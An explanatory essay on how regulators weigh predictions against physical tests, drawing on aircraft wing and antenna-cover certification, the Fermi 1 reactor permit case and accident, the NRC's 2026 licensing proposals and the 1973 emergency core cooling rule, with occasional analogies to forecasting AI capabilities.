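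The extrapolation was short, since the test had reached at least 97% of the required load and had shown where the wing would break. Still, the test that calibrated the model could not also be an independent check on it. The case for the reinforced wing relied on Airbus's understanding of the failure and on all the smaller tests that supported the model.

Boeing had a different problem with the 787, whose wings and fuselage are largely carbon-fibre composite. In tests on a full-size airframe in spring 2009, the area where the wing joins the fuselage came under more strain than the computer model had predicted. Layers of composite separated at the ends of the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing skin. In June, Boeing postponed the first flight, which was planned for days later, to reinforce the join.

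Boeing modified the test airframe and the flight-test aircraft, and repeated the test successfully in November 2009. The 787 first flew the next month. In March 2010, the test airframe's wings carried 1.5 times limit load, and certification followed in August 2011.

The 787's fault was local, where load passes from one structure to another. A model can correctly predict how an entire wing bends and still be wrong about the end of a stringer. For this kind of reason, EASA tells analysts to pay particular attention to joints and splices. Unlike Airbus, Boeing repeated the physical test on the redesigned join before anyone flew with it.

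These two cases can't be used to estimate how often structural models fail, because tests that go as predicted attract much less attention. They do show that full-scale tests were still finding errors in the two largest manufacturers' work after years of smaller tests and with a great deal of money at stake. The 787 test came before the first flight, so the error delayed Boeing and cost it money but put no crew at risk.

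### Antenna covers and computed airflow

Antenna covers are among the clearest successes for analysis. A large cover on the fuselage can disturb the air flowing back over the tail and make the aircraft shake. The European rule on vibration requires an airliner to be free of excessive vibration up to its demonstrated diving speed, which is higher than any speed it should reach in service. It also rules out any buffeting (shaking caused by unsteady air) that a pilot could feel in straight cruising flight up to the maximum operating speed.

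The direct way to show this is to fit the cover and fly the aircraft to those speeds. EASA's *Vibration and Buffeting* (2024) sets out an alternative called an equivalent safety finding, in which the agency accepts other evidence that the aircraft is as safe as the rule requires. The applicant must show that the cover does not invalidate the aircraft's original demonstration of compliance. It can point to similar designs that EASA has approved, and calculate the airflow and the structure's response. For the diving-speed requirement, it can also extrapolate from flights at lower speeds. If EASA accepts the airflow program's validation and results, the applicant doesn't have to make either of the high-speed flights.

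To be validated, the program must correctly predict whether shock waves form, where they sit and how strong they are, and where the flow separates from the surface. EASA prefers that these predictions be compared with flight data, but may accept suitable wind-tunnel data, and it wants to agree on the test cases in advance. The comparison should use a cover of similar shape, in a similar place on a similar airframe, at speeds up to the dive speed. An applicant who meets all these terms is extrapolating from one cover to a similar one, at speeds for which test data already exist.

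If the calculation for an antenna cover shows no shock waves or separated flow, EASA requires the applicant to also test the program on another configuration where these effects do occur. Matching test data without these effects is weak evidence that the program can predict them, because a program unable to predict shocks would match the data equally well. Similarly, if a forecasting method correctly predicts that small AI models lack a dangerous skill, that does not show it could predict the skill's appearance in a larger model.

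Calculating a change helps because some errors affect the models with and without the cover equally. If the program overstates the suction on the tail by 5% in both cases, the calculated difference will be close to right. The errors do not cancel if the cover creates a kind of flow that the program models badly, which is presumably why EASA puts so much weight on shock waves and flow separation.

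*Proposed Equivalent Safety Finding to CS 25.251(b)* contains the comments EASA received on an earlier version, along with its replies. Embraer objected that the alternative could be more work than the flight test it replaced. It argued that, for the aircraft's maker, flying to the diving speed costs little more than flying to the maximum operating speed and is not much riskier. EASA replied that it wanted to spare applicants experimental flights beyond the normal operating range, which some of them were not equipped to make. The alternative mainly benefits companies that modify aircraft they didn't design.

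Boeing asked for a wider scope, covering any external modification that might cause excessive vibration. EASA refused, partly because this would have required defining the potential for excessive vibration and how to demonstrate it. The agency wanted to cover limited changes away from the wings and control surfaces, which in practice meant changes to the fuselage.

EASA has since loosened both restrictions. The earlier version called for a flight to the maximum operating speed to check for buffeting in cruise, but the 2024 version lets an accepted calculation replace that flight. The 2024 finding can also apply to other external fairings if EASA agrees case by case. EASA has expanded the use of analysis in small steps, each close to what it had already accepted.

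The airflow calculation addresses only part of what approval requires. EASA's *Installation of Antennas on Large Aeroplanes (CS-25)* (2025) covers many other requirements, including fatigue, lightning and bird strikes, and warns that an antenna cover could break off and damage the aircraft or hurt people on the ground. The agency usually classes antenna installations as "non-significant" changes, which may let the applicant use an older version of the rules, but it wants that classification confirmed for every installation.

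Getting the data can be harder than doing the calculation. A company that did not design the aircraft may lack the original maker's figures for loads and materials. For a composite fuselage, EASA strongly recommends working with the maker, because an outsider would struggle to establish the material's strength or how it fails. An outside body checking an AI developer's forecast would face a similar difficulty, since the developer holds the training data and the results from smaller models.

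### Why new aircraft still have to fly

An antenna calculation starts from an aircraft that has already flown without shaking. A new airliner has no flight record, and section 25.21 requires calculations about its flying qualities to be based on tests. Many of the hardest questions also concern conditions such as stalls, where air separates from the wing and the approximations in airflow programs are least accurate.

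NASA's 2021 guide to certification by analysis, written by specialists from industry and universities, describes separated flow as one of the main technical obstacles and sets out the research needed to overcome it. That year, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) also published a recommended practice on using flight models in certification. The practice is meant to reduce flight testing and relies on flight data to show that the models can be trusted.

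Helicopter engineers have gone further in matching the evidence for a simulation to its use. The *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) start from the individual certification requirement, then have engineers judge the simulation's influence, predictability and credibility. Influence is how much the certification decision depends on the simulation, and predictability concerns how far the simulation goes beyond the test data. A simulation that replaces a test flight has more influence, and so needs better evidence, than one that only helps engineers choose which flights to make. For a regulator, asking whether a simulation is well enough supported for a particular use is more useful than asking whether it is valid in general.

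EUROCAE, a European standards body, has also published guidance for aircraft that take off vertically, such as electric air taxis. *Guidance on Using Simulation in Handling Qualities Certification of VTOL* (2026) lets manufacturers demonstrate "selected scenarios" through simulation, to save time and money and make testing less dangerous. Simulation is most attractive where flying would be most hazardous, such as when an engine fails close to the ground, but pilots have also collected the least data for checking simulations in those conditions.

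In the antenna exercise that Bekemeyer and colleagues set for other engineers, participants have to attach uncertainties to their predictions, including for conditions outside the range in which anyone has validated the models. An AIAA group is due to report on the exercise in January 2027. If competent teams give very different ranges for the load on the same pin, regulators will have good reason to keep asking for flight tests, even for a modification they have been approving by analysis for more than twenty years.

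## Fermi 1 and permission to build before safety questions are settled

An aircraft maker can test-fly a new airliner before it carries passengers, but nobody can test a full-size reactor until it is built. US law therefore lets a company build a reactor based on a prediction of its safety and leaves the final safety decision until later. The case that established this concerned Fermi 1, a reactor on the shore of Lake Erie about 30 miles from Detroit.

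### A reactor without a prototype

Fermi 1 was a fast breeder reactor. In most reactors, water slows the neutrons released when uranium atoms split, and the slow neutrons split more atoms. A fast reactor does not slow them. Spare neutrons turn a common form of uranium into plutonium, so the reactor can make more fuel than it uses, about 1.2 times as much in this design. Liquid sodium cools the reactor and can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

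The Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the head of the utility Detroit Edison, applied for a construction permit in January 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had a committee of outside experts to advise it on safety. The committee had little experience to go on. EBR-I, a small experimental fast reactor in Idaho, had partly melted its core in November 1955, when an experiment went out of control within two seconds. Tests had also shown that under some conditions its chain reaction sped up as the reactor got hotter. Designers want the reaction to slow down as the reactor heats up, which limits overheating.

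According to the NRC history *Insuring Against Catastrophe*, the committee gave its opinion on 6 June 1956. It knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe, but it had "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It also found it "impossible to say" whether even a larger research programme would produce enough evidence before the company wanted to start operating.

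Harvey Brooks, a Harvard professor who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was more optimistic than most members about the known problems. In a separate letter, he argued that experiments could answer the questions engineers had thought to ask, but a prototype was mainly useful for finding surprises. He wrote that surprises in new technology can come from matters of "apparently trivial detail". A larger experimental reactor, EBR-II, was due to start in 1959, too late to serve as a prototype for Fermi 1.

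The AEC issued the permit on 4 August 1956 without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. Under the permit, the company had to show that the final design gave reasonable assurance of public safety before it could operate the reactor.

### Two courts disagree

Three labour unions challenged the permit. After long hearings, the AEC confirmed it in 1959, finding reasonable assurance "for the purposes of this provisional construction permit" that a reactor of this general type could run at the site without undue risk. The AEC also admitted nobody had positively established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material. It expected research already under way to settle this question before the company finished building.

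The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit set the permit aside in *International Union of Electrical, Radio and Machine Workers v. United States* (1960). The court held that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation, and that predictions about the future course of science did not satisfy the law. It also objected to the site because about two million people lived within 30 miles. In its view, Congress did not intend a reactor to expose so many people to a possible disaster without compelling reasons.

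In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan began with the statute, which clearly required a definite safety finding before operation but did not specify what the AEC had to find before construction. The statute left the agency to decide that by regulation.

The regulation, an early version of section 50.35, allowed a permit when the applicant could not yet supply all the technical information. Brennan reasoned that a finding based on incomplete information about a "general type" of reactor could not require as much certainty as a finding about a final design. He added that, as a practical matter, reactors were changing quickly and builders might solve problems during construction that had seemed unsolvable at the start. Congress's committee on atomic energy had heard about the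 two-step practice many times without suggesting a change, and the AEC had used it for all nine of its permits for developmental power reactors.

The Court decided how much certainty the law required, not whether the AEC's prediction was correct. The unions had not denied that substantial evidence supported the prediction. The weaker finding was enough because it only allowed the company to spend its money on construction, not to load fuel and start the reactor.

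Justice William Douglas, joined by Justice Hugo Black, dissented, concluding that the statute required the safety finding before construction. The statute treated a construction permit as a kind of licence, and according to a congressional report, the AEC had to issue the later operating licence if the company built what the permit allowed. Douglas called the majority's interpretation a "light-hearted approach" to an extremely dangerous process.

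### The fuel melt of 1966

Fermi 1 sustained its first chain reaction in August 1963, and its operators then raised the power in stages. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes the warnings they missed. In June 1966, the sodium leaving one fuel element was 20 to 25% hotter than that leaving others. In August, at half power, the gap was 40 to 47%. Staff thought the temperature sensors might be faulty, moved four fuel elements to check, and restarted the reactor on 4 October. The next afternoon, at about 15% of full power, radiation alarms went off and the operators shut down the reactor, where two fuel elements had partly melted.

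A safety feature caused the accident. Late in the design, engineers worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction, so they added metal guides to spread it out and covered the guides with zirconium to resist the heat. Part of this lining came loose, and the sodium carried it up against the bottom of the core, where it blocked the coolant. Touran (2022) dates the safety feature to 1959 and puts the blockage at 97%.

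The accident fits Brooks's warning much better than the committee's specific fear that the chain reaction would speed up with heat, which it did not confirm. No experiment on temperature effects would have revealed a loose piece of lining, though a prototype with the same part might have. The 1956 reviewers could not have examined the lining, because engineers added it three years later. The failure was in the later checks, which the Supreme Court had relied on when it accepted weaker evidence at the start.

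Raising the power gradually probably limited the damage, and the ventilation system closed automatically when it detected radiation. The gradual increase was also meant to reveal problems early, and it did so in June, but the staff doubted their instruments. The company later removed the guides because it decided they served no useful safety purpose. The reactor restarted in 1970 and closed for good in 1972.

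### What a construction permit may leave open

Section 50.35 now asks for more than it did in 1961. The NRC, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, may issue a permit for an incomplete design only if it makes four findings, set out in the text that FindLaw reproduces:

1. The applicant has described the proposed design, including its main engineering criteria and the major features that protect the public.
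2. The missing information can reasonably wait, and the applicant will supply it in the final safety analysis report.
3. The applicant has identified any safety features that still need research, and will carry out a programme "reasonably designed to resolve any safety questions" about them.
4. There is reasonable assurance that the applicant will resolve those questions by the latest completion date in its application, and that the plant can run at the proposed site without undue risk.

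Suppose a design relies on a new kind of valve. The preliminary safety analysis report may leave the valve's exact dimensions for later, but it must state the valve's safety function, state that nobody has shown the valve works at the reactor's temperature, and describe the tests that will determine whether it does. The NRC judges whether those tests are likely to settle the question in time, and can require regular progress reports. If the valve fails the tests and the company has no acceptable replacement, the NRC can still refuse an operating licence when it reviews the final design.

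The rule makes the forecast fairly easy to check afterwards, because the permit file lists the open questions, the work that should answer them and a deadline. The forecast is still imprecise, because "reasonable assurance" has no probability attached. One reviewer might accept 80% confidence and another might want 99%.

Part 53, the newer set of rules for any reactor technology, keeps this structure. The findings in section 53.1333 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Issuance of construction permits*, repeat the older ones almost word for word. Section 53.1309, *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information*, is more explicit about evidence. The applicant must explain how it has shown, or will show, that each design feature meets the safety criteria, using analysis, tests, operating experience or a combination. If it has not yet shown this, it needs a plan that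 gives "reasonable confidence" that the evidence will be ready when it applies for an operating license.

The Hermes reactor in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is a recent example. Kairos Power received a construction permit for it under section 50.35 in December 2023. Hermes is a test reactor that produces up to 35 megawatts of heat and no electricity, with fuel pebbles in a molten fluoride salt. When Kairos applied, it still had to test how the pebbles behave, qualify a stainless steel for use at high temperature, and develop and validate the computer programs that model the core. It also had to test a fluidic diode, which lets coolant flow much more easily in one direction than the other and helps remove heat after the pumps stop.

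The deferred validation is the sharpest contrast with aviation. The FAA lets a seat model replace a crash test only after the manufacturer has compared that model with earlier crash tests. The NRC let Kairos start building before part of the validation was done, because the permit did not authorize Kairos to run Hermes. The reactor's low power and its fuel also helped. The fuel consists of tiny uranium particles in ceramic coatings that hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures. Hermes is meant to provide experience for larger reactors. Brooks similarly wanted results from EBR-II before the committee gave its final advice on an operating licence for Fermi 1.

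Construction permits for new types of reactor are becoming more common. NRC (2026) announced its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor, which was also the first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, the NRC published a 553-page proposal to overhaul its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). It responds to Executive Order 14300, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025 to speed up licensing. Several proposals in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would change what a company can do based on a prediction.

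The NRC proposes two changes to its rules on construction. Since 2007, its definition of "construction" has covered all work with a reasonable connection to radiological safety, and a company generally needs permission before starting such work. The new definition would cover only parts where the building work itself could affect an important safety function. The company would decide which parts those are, in many cases using a calculation of how likely each accident is. The NRC also proposes a general licence that would let construction begin once it has accepted an application for review, before it has made any of the findings in section 50.35. The licence would carry conditions on safety, security and the environment.

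Another change would more clearly separate the accidents that a plant's design must handle from rarer ones that need a less demanding analysis, using thresholds set in draft guidance. The NRC would also stop requiring every applicant to analyse the sudden ejection or dropping of a control rod, and would let them propose a different accident to test their reactivity controls.

A numerical threshold reduces arguments about which accidents count, but a new reactor's accident frequency has to be predicted. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold is one accident in 10,000 years of operation and a company calculates one in 20,000. If the true frequency is three times as high, the accident should fall under the stricter requirements. The mistake would be slow to show up in operation, since even 100 such reactors running for 50 years would accumulate only 5,000 reactor-years.

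The proposal closest to certification by analysis concerns calculation methods. Reactor operators now need NRC review before making some changes to the methods they use for safety analysis. Under a new section on the credibility of modelling, they could make those changes without review if they adopted an acceptable programme for verification, validation and measuring uncertainty. The NRC would then rely on the quality of a company's procedures instead of examining the change itself.

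The NRC argues that many new designs keep the nuclear parts separate from conventional equipment, and that it need not approve work that cannot affect safety. It has already granted exemptions on this basis. It estimates that the whole package would save the agency and industry $1.86 billion, or about $800 million after discounting future savings at 7% a year. A company that waits for a permit before starting any work also pays for the delay, even if the NRC eventually approves everything.

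Critics worry about the agency's independence. When Trump signed the order, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, warned that it would compromise the NRC and make a serious accident more likely. Fermi 1 suggests a more specific objection. Its zirconium lining was needed only after a meltdown, so an analyst who asked what would happen if it failed then might have ranked it as unimportant. But it caused harm by breaking off during normal operation. A good risk analysis would also consider that kind of failure, but letting companies sort the parts before the NRC has completed its review removes one chance to catch an omission.

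The overhaul was still only a proposal in late October 2026, although the order had set a deadline of November 2026 for the final rules. On 22 October, the agency called its rule on reactors previously tested by the energy and war departments the first major change to its reactor rules to be finalised under the order (*NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The separate rule that narrows the advisory committee's work would still have sent the committee a design as novel as Fermi 1.

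### How courts review a scientific prediction

In 1961, the Supreme Court deferred to the AEC's reading of the law and did not question its scientific judgement. American courts now treat legal interpretation and scientific judgement differently. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's long-standing view. If the Fermi question were new today, a court could not accept the NRC's interpretation merely because it was reasonable.

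Courts still give agencies' scientific predictions much more deference. The leading case is *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume, when weighing a plant's environmental effects, that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful. An environmental group objected that nobody could be so sure. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science", a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

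Her opinion also gave reasons specific to the case. The NRC had discussed the uncertainty openly and used the assumption for a limited purpose. Other figures in the same calculation overstated releases, so the total was not obviously too low. A court applying this approach asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and explained its decision rationally, not whether the prediction is right. Nor can the court readily demand a more searching procedure, which the Supreme Court had ruled out in 1978 in a dispute over the Vermont Yankee plant. Metzger (2005), in *The Story of Vermont Yankee*, ranks that decision among the most important on how courts oversee agencies.

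Recent rulings mostly continue in this direction. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit upheld an exemption that helped California's Diablo Canyon plant stay open while it sought a longer licence. The court held in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the record supported the NRC's finding of no undue risk. In 2025, the Supreme Court told judges to defer to agencies on the scope and depth of environmental reviews. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court* (2025), a law firm's analysis, suggests this could let the NRC narrow its own reviews considerably. The Supreme Court ruling, like *Baltimore Gas*, concerned environmental law, so neither directly sets the standard for a safety finding.

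Courts do not always defer to the NRC. In *New York v. NRC* (2012), the D.C. Circuit rejected the agency's conclusion that reactor sites could safely store spent fuel for 60 years after a plant's licence expired. The NRC had relied partly on the fact that leaks from storage pools had done little harm so far, without explaining why that would continue. The judges held that past leaks were not enough to predict future ones, since the fuel would stay in the pools for much longer.

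The same court returned to the issue in October 2025, when environmental groups challenged a rule on reviews for extending reactor licences. Judge Patricia Millett asked how a risk assessment could be reasonable if it looked at past risk and not "the risk to come", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear License Renewal Case Hinges on Scope of Future Risk* (2025). An agency that explains its extrapolation will usually win, even if the explanation later proves wrong. Courts can therefore make a regulator explain its reasoning, but they are a poor substitute for technical reviewers who can find mistakes in it.

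### Does money already spent decide the outcome?

Justice Douglas's most lasting objection was that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". He added that no agency wants to be responsible for a white elephant. Brennan answered that the law did not let the AEC consider the investment, that the company had knowingly accepted the risk, and that the Court could not assume officials would exceed their powers. Brennan's answer is legally sound, but Douglas's objection was about how officials behave under pressure.

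The early history of Fermi 1 supports him. On 28 June 1956, three weeks after the advisory committee's letter, AEC chairman Lewis Strauss told a congressional subcommittee that the company had already spent $8 million and that he would attend the groundbreaking on 8 August. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the construction permit, which it issued four days before the planned ceremony. The D.C. Circuit later thought it "plainly probable, in a high degree" that a company with a construction permit would also get permission to operate.

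The pressure to approve a finished plant would exist even if everyone ignored the money already spent. The company expected Fermi 1 to cost about $44 million. Suppose a working plant would be worth $60 million (an invented figure). Refusing permission before construction would cost the company the $16 million it stood to gain. Refusing permission to operate after construction would cost it $60 million, because the $44 million would already be spent. An AI developer is in a similar position when it tests a finished model, because it has already paid for most of the training.

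Later cases are less one-sided. In January 1984, an NRC licensing board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the contractors' quality checks. An appeal panel sent the case back for more evidence, and the board approved the plant that October. The NRC had also halted safety-related work at the Zimmer plant in Ohio over poor quality control. Its owners, who had described it as 97% complete, gave up on nuclear power the same January and converted the plant to burn coal. Lasting refusals of a finished plant are hard to find, but this is weak evidence that the operating licence is a formality, since companies usually repair the faults or abandon the project first.

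Once a company has spent money building a plant, the question seems to change from whether the plant should exist to which repairs would be enough. That may be acceptable for bad welds or missing records, but it works badly for the site, which was central to the dispute over Fermi 1, because a company cannot move a finished reactor away from two million people. The NRC therefore needs its strongest evidence on irreversible choices before it permits construction. The 2026 proposal keeps the agency's preference for thinly populated sites, but would allow sites in more densely populated areas if an assessment of risks and benefits justified them.

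Under the proposed general licence, the pressure would start earlier, since a company could spend heavily before the NRC had made even the weaker finding. The executive order also directs the agency to set strict thresholds for when it can demand design changes after construction has begun. In the July proposal, these thresholds apply to plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence, whose designs the NRC has already reviewed. A first-of-its-kind reactor with only a construction permit would still need a full review of its final design before it could operate.

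## Emergency core cooling: a disputed prediction and the rule that followed

A company that wants an operating licence for a US reactor has to show by calculation that the plant would survive a loss-of-coolant accident, in which a pipe breaks and the water cooling the core escapes. In 1970 and 1971, small experiments in Idaho cast doubt on these calculations while the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was relying on them to license large plants. After a long and hostile hearing, the AEC wrote many of the assumptions into a binding rule and made most of them pessimistic. Under that rule, a plant's compliance can depend on a prediction that nobody believes is accurate.

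### What happens when a large pipe breaks

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind in the United States, water at about 600°F flows past the fuel. Pressure about 150 times that of the atmosphere keeps the water from boiling. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops suddenly and much of the water flashes into steam. Most of the water and steam rushes out of the break within about half a minute, a stage engineers call the blowdown.

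Without water to slow the neutrons, the chain reaction stops. But the radioactive products of earlier fission keep giving off heat, at first about 6% of the reactor's full power. A plant that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would still be producing about 180 megawatts, with very little water left to carry it away.

As the pressure falls, nitrogen gas pushes emergency water out of tanks called accumulators and into the reactor vessel, and pumps then add more. The water has to fill the bottom of the vessel before it can rise through the core. If this takes too long, the zirconium alloy cladding around the fuel swells and may burst. Very hot cladding also reacts with steam, which produces hydrogen and more heat and makes the metal brittle. Brittle cladding can shatter when cold water reaches it, and broken fuel is harder to cool than intact rods.

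Danger and cost aside, staging one accident in a commercial plant would answer only part of the question. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) explains that the outcome depends on the size and position of the break, the condition of the fuel, which equipment works and what the operators do. There are far too many combinations of these to investigate every one.

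The AEC did plan to stage the accident in a small reactor built for the purpose, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT). *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) describes how the project fell years behind. In 1967, the AEC changed the aim from studying an accident without emergency cooling to testing whether the cooling worked, which meant redesigning the reactor. The contractor managed the project badly, and the AEC was giving priority to breeder reactors. Its spending on safety research for water-cooled reactors fell from over $30 million a year in the mid-1960s to about $23 million. By early 1970, the AEC expected to run the first LOFT accident tests with nuclear fuel in late 1974.

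Meanwhile, companies were ordering much larger plants. Edson Case, who directed the AEC's work on reactor standards, said in 1967 that data from existing plants could be extrapolated to the new ones, but asked "how much confidence can one place in these extrapolations".

### The Semiscale tests

Semiscale was a much simpler rig in Idaho, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. *Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) describes a core of 120 heater pins that could produce about 1.5 megawatts. The heated part was 9 inches long, compared with about 12 feet in a commercial reactor. The rig had one cooling loop, while commercial plants have two to four.

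Calculations of the accident had assumed that emergency water would stay in the vessel and refill it. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests*, the tests of 1970 and 1971 showed that steam pressure could in some cases keep any of the water from reaching the core. In two of the early tests, water collected at the bottom of the vessel during injection, then flowed out through the break as soon as injection ended.

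The investigators suspected that the accumulator's nitrogen, which followed the water into the vessel, was forcing the water out. They ran two more tests with a fast valve to shut off the gas, and a third without emergency water for comparison. Even with the gas shut off, the water escaped. For the first 8 to 10 seconds of injection, steam flowing backwards through the core carried most of it out of the break. As the steam slowed, water gathered at the bottom of the vessel until it blocked the steam's path. Pressure then built up and was released in bursts that eventually drove out almost all the water. Olson reports that the bottom of the vessel never held more than about 75 lb of water, too little to reach the core, although the accumulator had started with enough to cover it. Cladding temperatures were much the same with and without emergency water.

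These results did not show that the same thing would happen in a reactor. Olson warned that the differences between the rig and a large reactor made "any direct extrapolation" invalid, and that the rig's parts were not meant to be scale models. The rig had only one loop, so the steam had fewer ways out. Water also boils more readily in a smaller vessel, because each pound of it touches more hot metal. If the vessel is one-tenth as large in every dimension, each pound touches ten times as much.

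But the tests were meant to check the computer programs, and a small rig could do that fairly. A program based on general equations of flow and heat should predict what happens in a small vessel when given that vessel's dimensions. If it doesn't predict that the water will leave, it is missing something that may also matter in a large vessel. The same reasoning would apply to a method of forecasting AI capabilities that failed on small models.

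### The interim criteria and the hearing

On 29 June 1971, the AEC issued four interim criteria, effective immediately, including a 2,300°F limit on calculated cladding temperature. It said it was responding to new information from industry design changes and the Semiscale tests (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). Opponents asked the AEC to shut down 20 plants or reduce their power, arguing that the criteria were inadequate. The AEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Nader v. NRC* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975).

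A public hearing on the criteria opened in January 1972. According to the Federal Register of 4 January 1974, it lasted 125 days and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The main participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a group of utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of about 60 organisations and individuals. The Union of Concerned Scientists led the coalition's technical case. By April 1973, the coalition had spent more than 50 days questioning the other participants' witnesses.

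Some of the most damaging testimony came from the AEC's own experts. The staff called five witnesses from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor that ran Semiscale. Some of these witnesses initially disagreed with parts of the staff's position. Two staff members, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, disagreed with most of it. They argued that nobody could describe the emergency system's performance well enough to provide a clear basis for licensing. The AEC's advisory committee on safety said some parts of the analysis had not yet been "proven to be conservative", but that current reactors could run without undue risk if the AEC applied the criteria properly.

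The AEC did not allow the hearing to consider what might break a pipe or how likely a break was. The staff defended this by arguing that the rule assumed the accident had already happened. This kept the hearing manageable, but it also meant the AEC could not weigh the cost of stricter limits against the chance of needing them.

The coalition asked whether approved calculations with acceptable results could become unacceptable if their inputs changed within the range of uncertainty. The staff replied that the question made no sense. The Atomic Energy Commission explained in its closing statement that total uncertainty has to be judged from a realistic calculation, and that adding another pessimistic assumption to an already pessimistic calculation does not measure it. The staff was right about the statistics, but this meant it could not say how pessimistic its method was without the realistic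 calculation it had decided not to require.

The staff argued that an accurate prediction was "not needed for safety evaluation", and that it was enough to make the calculation so unfavourable that a real accident was very unlikely to be worse than the calculated one.

### The limits and the reasons for them

The AEC announced its decision on 28 December 1973 and published the rule a week later. The current version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, keeps the same five requirements:

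1. The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F anywhere.
2. Calculated oxidation must not exceed 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
3. The calculated hydrogen must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
4. The core must keep a shape that water can cool.
5. After the first cooling succeeds, the system must keep the core temperature acceptably low for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

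The first two limits are meant to keep the cladding from becoming too brittle. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) traces them through the hearing records. Researchers at Oak Ridge had squeezed rings of oxidised cladding until they cracked. Rings oxidised at 2,400°F were much more brittle than those oxidised at 2,200°F or below, even when they had taken up similar amounts of oxygen. A limit on oxidation alone would therefore have missed some of the damage.

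Companies using the AEC's method must calculate oxidation with the Baker-Just equation, which two researchers derived from experiments published in 1962:

w² = 33.3 × 10⁶ × t × e^(−45,500 / RT)

Here w is the zirconium consumed, in milligrams per square centimetre of surface, t is the time in seconds and T is the temperature in kelvin. R is the gas constant, 1.987 calories per mole per kelvin. Because temperature appears in the exponent, a small rise in temperature increases oxidation considerably. At 2,300°F, the equation gives about a third more oxidation than at 2,200°F over the same time.

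Suppose the cladding is 0.6 mm thick and stays at 2,200°F. Oxidation takes about 12 minutes to reach 17% if steam touches only the outside, but about 3 minutes if the cladding has burst and steam touches both sides. This is one reason the 1974 rule required companies to calculate swelling and bursting.

The 17% limit applies to oxidation calculated with the Baker-Just equation. The equation tends to overestimate oxidation at high temperatures, so 17% calculated with a more accurate equation would represent more damage. A petitioner later objected that the 1962 experiments did not reproduce conditions in a real accident (Federal Register, 2005), but the NRC kept the equation.

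### The assumptions in Appendix K

The rule's Appendix K sets out how to calculate the course of the accident. In one paper, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff count about 40 required or acceptable features. The table gives some of the most important, taken from *Appendix K to Part 50* of the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Subject | What the calculation must assume |
| --- | --- |
| Power before the accident | Normally at least 1.02 times the licensed power, with the most uneven distribution of heat the licence allows |
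| Decay heat from fission products | 1.2 times the values in a 1971 draft standard, as if the reactor had been running forever |
| Reaction of cladding with steam | The Baker-Just rate, with an unlimited supply of steam |
| Emergency water | All water injected while steam can carry it out of the break is lost, if the break is on the inlet side |
| Boiling during blowdown | Once the most efficient kind of boiling stops at a point on the cladding, it does not return there |
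| Equipment | The most damaging single failure has occurred in the emergency system |
| Slow refilling of the core | Steam alone cools the fuel while the water rises by less than an inch a second |

The rule on lost emergency water deals directly with the Semiscale result. Companies had to count all the emergency water as lost until they could justify saying that the steam no longer swept it away, so the AEC did not have to decide how much would escape from a full-size vessel.

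A 2% increase in power and a 20% increase in decay heat together multiply decay heat by 1.02 × 1.2, or about 1.22, so the 180 megawatts in the 3,000-megawatt plant become about 220. Appendix K also combines conditions that cannot occur together. The staff said the calculation had to use the highest values of both stored heat and decay heat, although the fuel reaches them at different stages of its life.

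The temperature limit applies to the hottest point on the hottest fuel rod. In an example from the manufacturer Babcock & Wilcox, when that rod reached about 2,200°F, almost 80% of the rods stayed below 1,900°F and fewer than half went above 1,500°F. The staff thought the limit was several hundred degrees lower than necessary. Electrically heated test bundles had reached 2,900°F, and water could still flow through and cool them.

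### How fixed assumptions made the calculation usable in law

Experts who disagreed about the true temperature could often agree on which assumptions would raise the calculated one, and that was enough agreement to write a rule. The AEC could then check whether the company had followed the required steps and whether the calculated temperature was below 2,200°F, without having to settle the physics of every accident at every licensing hearing.

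Companies had to submit a complete listing of each computer program they used. The staff wanted them to report any change to the model that shifted the calculated temperature by more than 20°F (today's threshold is 50°F). Otherwise, a company could have kept adjusting its program until the plant passed.

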